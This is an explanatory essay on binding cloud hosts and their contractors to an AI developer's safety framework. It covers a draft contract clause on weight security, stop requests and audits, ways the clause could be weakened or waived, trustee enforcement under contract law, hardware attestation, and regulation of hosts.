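Securing the model's weights matters most for the hosts, which hold complete copies. Stopping on request may matter most for the tester, which sometimes runs a model with its safeguards turned off.

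No partner can take over the decision to release a model, but a host can make it harder for the developer to skip a step. Cedar, Elm's cloud host, could refuse to run a new version until Elm sends a signed statement that it has finished the tests in its framework.

A commitment also has to be specific before another company can follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to make stealing its model weights "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors", and scores the plan at zero for measurable security thresholds. If a contract used that wording, a company hosting the weights wouldn't know which security measures to install.

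### A draft clause

Suppose Cedar both trains and serves Elm's model. Elm's lawyer might start with five lines, one for each of the choices in every flow-down:

1. This clause applies to any company that holds the Model's weights, or whose staff can reach a machine that holds them.
2. The company will protect the weights and monitor use of the Model as Elm's Safety Framework, as amended, requires. It will record everyone who gains access to the weights, report any suspected theft or misuse to Elm within 24 hours, and stop running the Model within one hour of Elm's request.
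3. The company will put this clause, including this line, into its contract with every other company that line 1 covers. It will give Elm a list of those companies and answer for their failures as its own.
4. Once a year, an assessor whom Elm chooses and pays may inspect the company's systems, records and premises.
5. Elm may enforce this clause by court order, and may remove the weights without penalty if the company breaks it.

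Line 1 makes access to the weights the trigger, so the clause applies whether or not a cloud host counts as a subcontractor, and regardless of the size of a maintenance contract. The GSA's clause, by contrast, depends on who handles government data. A reseller that only sends requests to the model falls outside line 1 and would need a shorter clause on monitoring, reports and cutting off customers.

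None of the duties in line 2 makes Cedar responsible for what the model decides to do, which should make them easier to accept. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), which Microsoft helped to fund, Reed, Austria and colleagues expect suppliers to resist promises about AI agents whose actions they can't predict. The one-hour stop is the most expensive duty, since hospitals and banks may be using the model at the time. Cedar would want Elm to cover any claims from those customers.

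Line 3 extends the clause to lower tiers and gives Elm a list of the parties in them. Without that list, Elm could see little of the chain beyond the partners it has contracts with, a limit that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), borrowing a term from earlier research, calls the "accountability horizon."

Line 4 provides the proof. It also stops Cedar from choosing its own assessor, since letting the audited party choose has produced lenient audits elsewhere. Line 5 makes Elm the enforcer and relies on court orders and removal, because compensation can't recover a stolen copy.

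### When the developer weakens its own framework

Suppose Elm's framework of January 2027 requires two people to approve any access to the weights and requires hosts to keep access logs for 12 months. In June Elm rewrites it so that one person's approval is enough, but hosts must keep the logs for 24 months. Cedar's duties after June depend on a few words in line 2.

| How line 2 describes the framework | Approvals needed | Months of logs |
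|---|---|---|
| "as amended" | One | 24 |
| "as published in January 2027" | Two | 12 |
| "as published in January 2027, with any stricter later measure" | Two | 24 |

Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, meaning that a contract makes another document part of its terms by naming it. The words "as amended" also bring in later changes to that document, so Elm can reduce Cedar's duties by editing its own website, without anyone signing anything. If Anthropic's hosting contracts had used this wording in May 2025, its new footnote on insiders could have reduced its hosts' duties on the day it appeared.

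A lawyer might still choose "as amended", because it keeps every partner on the same version without renegotiation. Cedar would worry that Elm might also add an expensive measure without renegotiation, and would probably ask for a limit on the cost or a right to leave.

Naming the January version means that Elm needs Cedar's consent to change the duties. This protection is limited, because Cedar saves money by agreeing to a weaker version. Hosts may even press for weaker commitments themselves. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies will easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Hermle and Leicht reasoned that the investors and compute providers behind billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns.

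Fixed terms also go out of date. If the January framework names an encryption method and researchers break it in March, Cedar could keep its promise while using encryption that no longer works. The third wording handles this better because Elm can add a new method. But obsolete duties accumulate under it, and somebody has to decide whether a replacement is stricter. If Elm decides alone, the wording works much like "as amended". A developer that can never drop a pointless measure will also promise fewer measures.

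Elm could also weaken the framework by changing when its protections apply, even if the list of protections stays the same. For example, if the two-person rule applies only to models above a certain level of danger and Elm raises that level, Cedar's duties under any of the three wordings might never begin. The draft should therefore attach the measures to a named model from the day Cedar receives its weights, regardless of how dangerous Elm later judges the model to be.

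Even a well-drafted line 2 binds only Cedar. Elm could relax the rules in its own offices, and Cedar would have no reason to complain. To hold Elm to its framework, the clause must include a promise from Elm, and someone outside the deal must want Elm to keep it.

### When the host refuses audits

Suppose Cedar signs the clause but then turns the assessor away. It has legitimate reasons, since an outsider inspecting its machines might learn things that endanger its other customers, and hundreds of customers might ask for the same access. Elm can sue or move its weights to another provider, but lawsuits are slow and spare computing capacity is scarce.

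Anthropic's May 2026 deal to lease computing capacity from SpaceX, which had just absorbed the rival developer xAI, shows how exposed a developer can be to its supplier. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reports that Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but that under the terms in a SpaceX filing, either company could leave on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk instead described a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that. Either way, a developer that insisted on an audit could have three months to replace capacity worth almost $4 billion over that time.

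Musk also wrote that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether the contract contains this term. Such a term could help in an emergency, but its wording is so loose that a rival could also use it for commercial advantage. This is a reason to define precisely when a host may stop a model on its own initiative.

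Hosts do accept audits when enough customers have to ask for them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires banks and other regulated firms to make sure that their outsourced IT suppliers cooperate with the regulator and give it, the firm and the firm's auditors access to data and premises. A single bank would have struggled to get special terms, but this requirement led suppliers to offer them to financial firms, as Reed and colleagues explain.

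#### Proof from the hardware

Confidential computing could replace part of an inspection. The chip encrypts its memory with keys that the host's software never holds. At launch, the hardware also produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. Elm can trace the signature to the chip's manufacturer and check the record before sending the key that unlocks its weights. If Cedar has changed the software, the record won't match, and Elm can withhold the key.

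Confidential computing closes much of the gap that ordinary encryption leaves. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects the weights while the model runs, including on the links between several AI chips. As recently as April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that AI chips couldn't do this for work spread across more than one chip. Covering a whole training run, which uses hundreds or thousands of chips, is harder.

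The signed record describes only what the machine loaded at launch, so it won't reveal a flaw in Elm's software that a thief exploits later. Relying on the record also shifts trust from one company to another. *EnclaveX* (2026), which presents a system of this kind, places the root of trust in the chip vendor's hardware instead of the host's software. That helps if Cedar buys its chips from Nvidia. But if a host designs its own chips, as Google and Amazon do for some of their machines, a developer that wants protection from the host must still trust it. Researchers have also published practical attacks on such hardware, and a host can work on the machines in private for as long as it wants.

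A chip also cannot show that Cedar reported a theft on time or vetted its technicians. Elm would still need a person to check those duties, though the inspection could be shorter and less intrusive.

The same technology could help hosts confirm that a developer ran its safety tests, which they can't see for themselves. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running a test inside protected hardware, so that an auditor can verify the result without seeing the model. Cedar could then ask for that proof, instead of Elm's signed statement, before it accepts a new version. The proof would show that Elm ran the agreed test on that model, but not that the test was a good one.

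### When the host's contractor breaches

Suppose an engineer at Dogwood, the firm that maintains Cedar's machines, copies the weights. Dogwood's staff can reach the machines, so line 1 covers Dogwood and line 3 required Cedar to bind it.

If Cedar did so, line 5 gives Elm an unusual advantage. The words "Elm may enforce this clause", copied into the contract between Cedar and Dogwood, make Elm a third-party beneficiary of that contract. Elm can then ask a court to order Dogwood to hand over its copies, without waiting for Cedar to act. Line 2 also names Elm, so Dogwood must report the theft directly to Elm.

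If Cedar left the clause out, Elm's contract claim is only against Cedar, up to any cap on damages.

The list of companies is also useful before a theft, because it shows how many people could commit one. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 companies. A security executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, thought that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and said of the leak, "It was bound to happen". Those people could use the model but not copy its weights. Still, a developer that sees that thousands of people have access might decide to give it to fewer, which would probably help more than adding duties to the contract.

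### When developer and host quietly waive the clause

Suppose Cedar can't finish its new access controls on time, and Elm needs the machines for a product launch. They agree in a short letter to suspend line 2 until the end of the year.

The letter is normally valid. The parties to a contract can amend its terms. A party can also waive a term, which leaves the wording in place but gives up the right to insist on it. A waiver may not need a letter. If Elm skips the yearly inspection three times, Cedar can argue that Elm has given up the right to inspect for those years. Elm could still truthfully tell the public that its hosting contracts contain strict security terms.

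Adding a sentence that forbids changes won't solve this, because the same two companies can delete that sentence.

The parties to a contract can agree to remove a term, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in 2026. Their contract gave Microsoft certain exclusive rights until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of work. Under the version they announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would verify any claim that OpenAI had achieved AGI. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the verification process were unchanged, according to a history of the clause by Willison, a software developer and blogger. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. It eliminated the AGI clause, according to iClarified's *Microsoft and OpenAI Revise Partnership, Remove AGI Clause and Exclusivity*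 (2026).

The planned role for outside experts didn't stop the two companies from removing the term that created it. They announced the change openly, and the clause mainly divided commercial rights, so this wasn't a secret retreat from a safety promise.

#### When an outsider's right becomes permanent

An outsider can block such a deal only if it holds a right that the parties can't take back. Many US courts follow a rule in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and lawyers. Section 311 of the Restatement generally leaves the parties free to change or cancel a promise that benefits an outsider. They lose that freedom if, before the outsider hears of the change, one of three things happens:

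- the outsider reasonably relies on the promise and materially changes its position as a result
- the outsider sues to enforce the promise
- the outsider accepts the promise at the request of one of the parties

The parties can also give up the freedom from the start, by making the outsider's right irrevocable in the contract itself.

The Illinois Supreme Court's decision in *Olson v. Etheridge* (1997) shows why the rule matters. Four people had sold a tractor dealership on credit. One of the buyers, Dean Etheridge, later sold half of his shares to August Engelhaupt, who promised to take over half of Etheridge's debt to the sellers. With Etheridge's agreement, Engelhaupt then settled this obligation by paying a bank that Etheridge also owed. The sellers sued Engelhaupt on his promise to Etheridge.

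Under an Illinois rule from 1884, the sellers would have won, because an outsider's right became permanent as soon as the parties signed. The court replaced that rule with section 311, which it described as the majority view. It reasoned that two parties should be free to change their deal if the change doesn't harm an outsider who gave nothing for the promise. It sent the case back so the sellers could try to show that they had relied on the promise, sued in time or accepted it when asked.

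#### Rewriting lines 2 and 5

Elm and Cedar could name an independent trustee and give it a right that meets this test. In line 2, they would replace "as amended" with the January 2027 version and any stricter later measure. Line 5 would become:

5. The Trustee may enforce this clause against Elm and the company by court order. This right is irrevocable. While the company holds the weights, no amendment, waiver or replacement of this clause takes effect, and Elm may not accept weaker protection, unless the Trustee agrees in writing.

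The trustee should also sign a short acceptance, at the companies' request, on the day the companies sign the contract. Suppose the companies sign on 1 January and agree their secret letter on 1 June. Because the trustee accepted in January, it can still enforce line 2 in August. If the trustee had never accepted or relied on the promise, and the contract didn't make its right irrevocable, the letter would have ended Cedar's duty. Once the trustee had heard about the letter, it would be too late to sue.

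Two things could undo this work. First, standard terms often deny rights to everyone except the parties, as the share-sale agreement in *Prouty v. Gores Technology Group* did, so the lawyer must make an exception for the trustee. Second, Cedar could normally raise any defence it has against Elm against the trustee too, as the Illinois Supreme Court explained. If Elm stopped paying its bills, Cedar might argue that it no longer had to follow the clause. It would be safer for the trustee to sign as a full party, with Cedar promising to protect the weights whether or not Elm pays.

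The trustee also needs information, because it can't challenge a letter it has never seen. Cedar should send its incident reports to the trustee as well as to Elm, and the trustee should choose the yearly assessor. The trustee needs the power to seek court orders because it loses no money when Cedar breaks the clause, so it could probably recover very little in damages.

The clause would keep protecting the weights that Cedar already holds, but Elm and Cedar could leave it out of the contract for Elm's next model, and the new, more dangerous weights would then be unprotected. Elm could promise the trustee to include the clause in every future hosting contract, but it would have to make that promise before it knew what the next model could do or how badly it would need the machines.

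### Who should hold the right

A trustee isn't the only possible enforcer.

| Enforcer | Why it would act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The law gives it the job | Needs legal powers and expertise |
| Independent trustee | It has no other job | Depends on whoever appoints and funds it |
| Insurer | It pays if something goes wrong | Can exclude the risk instead |
| Customer | It wants a lawful, reliable service | Rarely sees the host, and dislikes interruptions |

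A great advantage of regulation is that Elm and Cedar can't waive a statute. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a law on advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators in Congress were working in September on a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

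A law that applies only to developers can still give them reason to bind their hosts. A House bill introduced in July would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company that ignored a federal order to shut a model down could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. If Cedar took five days to switch off Elm's model, Elm might owe $100 million. Elm would therefore have a strong reason to insist on the one-hour stop in line 2.

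Companies can appoint a trustee without waiting for a law. The trustee could read hosting contracts and audit reports in confidence, which answers the objection that publishing them would help thieves. But Elm shouldn't be able to choose the trustee, pay it year by year and dismiss it. Several developers could instead pay into a central fund, like the one that paid the auditors in Gujarat. The fund would have to be large, because the trustee might need to sue two of the richest companies in the world.

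Insurers have money at stake and can demand inspections as a condition of cover, but their losses differ from society's. Suppose a theft would cost Elm $1 billion and might also help somebody commit mass murder. An insurer that covers $200 million of Elm's losses has no financial reason to spend more than that to prevent the theft, and it can write the policy to exclude the worst cases.

Customers acting alone have the weakest position. A bank that buys from Elm has no contract with Cedar, and it may suffer more from a sudden shutdown than from a theft of weights. Customers become useful when a regulator tells a whole industry what to demand, as the Financial Conduct Authority did.

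A trustee is the best choice available now for the draft clause, but a regulator would be better if a legislature gave it the power. The two could also work together, with the trustee reporting breaches it lacks the money to pursue.

### Putting the duties on hosts by law

A legislature could also regulate Cedar directly instead of relying on the contract. Heim and colleagues made the fullest case for this in 2024. They would require hosts to secure AI systems, keep records of customers' computing, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. They compare hosts to banks, which must check their customers' identities, and airlines, which must refuse some passengers. A few hosts serve many AI companies, so a regulator would have fewer businesses to supervise. The scheme would apply only to customers that use enormous amounts of computing.

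The case is strongest for securing AI systems. The proposal points out that data centres holding health or defence data already have to meet special security rules. A similar rule for model weights would bind Cedar even if Elm never asked, and it would stay in force whatever the two companies agreed by letter.

Verification is harder to justify. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics considered identity checks by cloud companies incompatible with privacy rules. It also doubts that monitoring content on the necessary scale would be lawful or commercially viable. The 2024 proposal avoids some of these problems by relying on billing and technical data about a few large companies, but such data can't show whether a model is dangerous.

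The power to cut customers off again raises the problem of rivals, since a host could use it against a competitor. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that competition authorities were already investigating ties between hosts and AI companies, but they expect their measures to have a limited effect because so few companies would be involved. The small number limits the burden on the wider market, but it doesn't protect a developer whose host sells a competing model, since those few companies are the ones competing hardest. A regulator, not the host, should therefore decide when to cut a developer off.

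The scheme would also need other countries to join, or developers could move their work to places with looser rules. It partly built on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Britain already has a narrower law, under which the Treasury has been able since 2025 to designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Designated suppliers must assess themselves every year and take part in tests and incident exercises. Reed and colleagues expect all the major model suppliers to become candidates for designation once banks depend on them. But the law is meant to keep banks running, so a host could comply with it even while someone stole a copy of the model's weights.

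*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a public register that would show which company controls each layer of an AI system, from the computers to the records of what it did. A court could then hold the company that controls a layer liable when that layer fails, and victims would not have to reconstruct the chain after an accident. But Dogwood's theft involves one company's engineer, another's machines and a third's weights, so a register might not settle who controlled what.

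Until such laws exist, developers have to bargain for the terms. Elm could join other developers and demand the same clause from every host, which would be hard for Cedar to refuse. But competitors who agree on the terms they will accept from suppliers may face an antitrust investigation. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this risk may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation would clearly do good.

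A public body could write the terms instead. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act encourages the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for contracts between companies in the AI supply chain. That provision mainly helps companies that build high-risk systems get information from their suppliers, but the same method would suit a clause on model weights. Each developer could then propose the official text to its host without having to agree on terms with its rivals.
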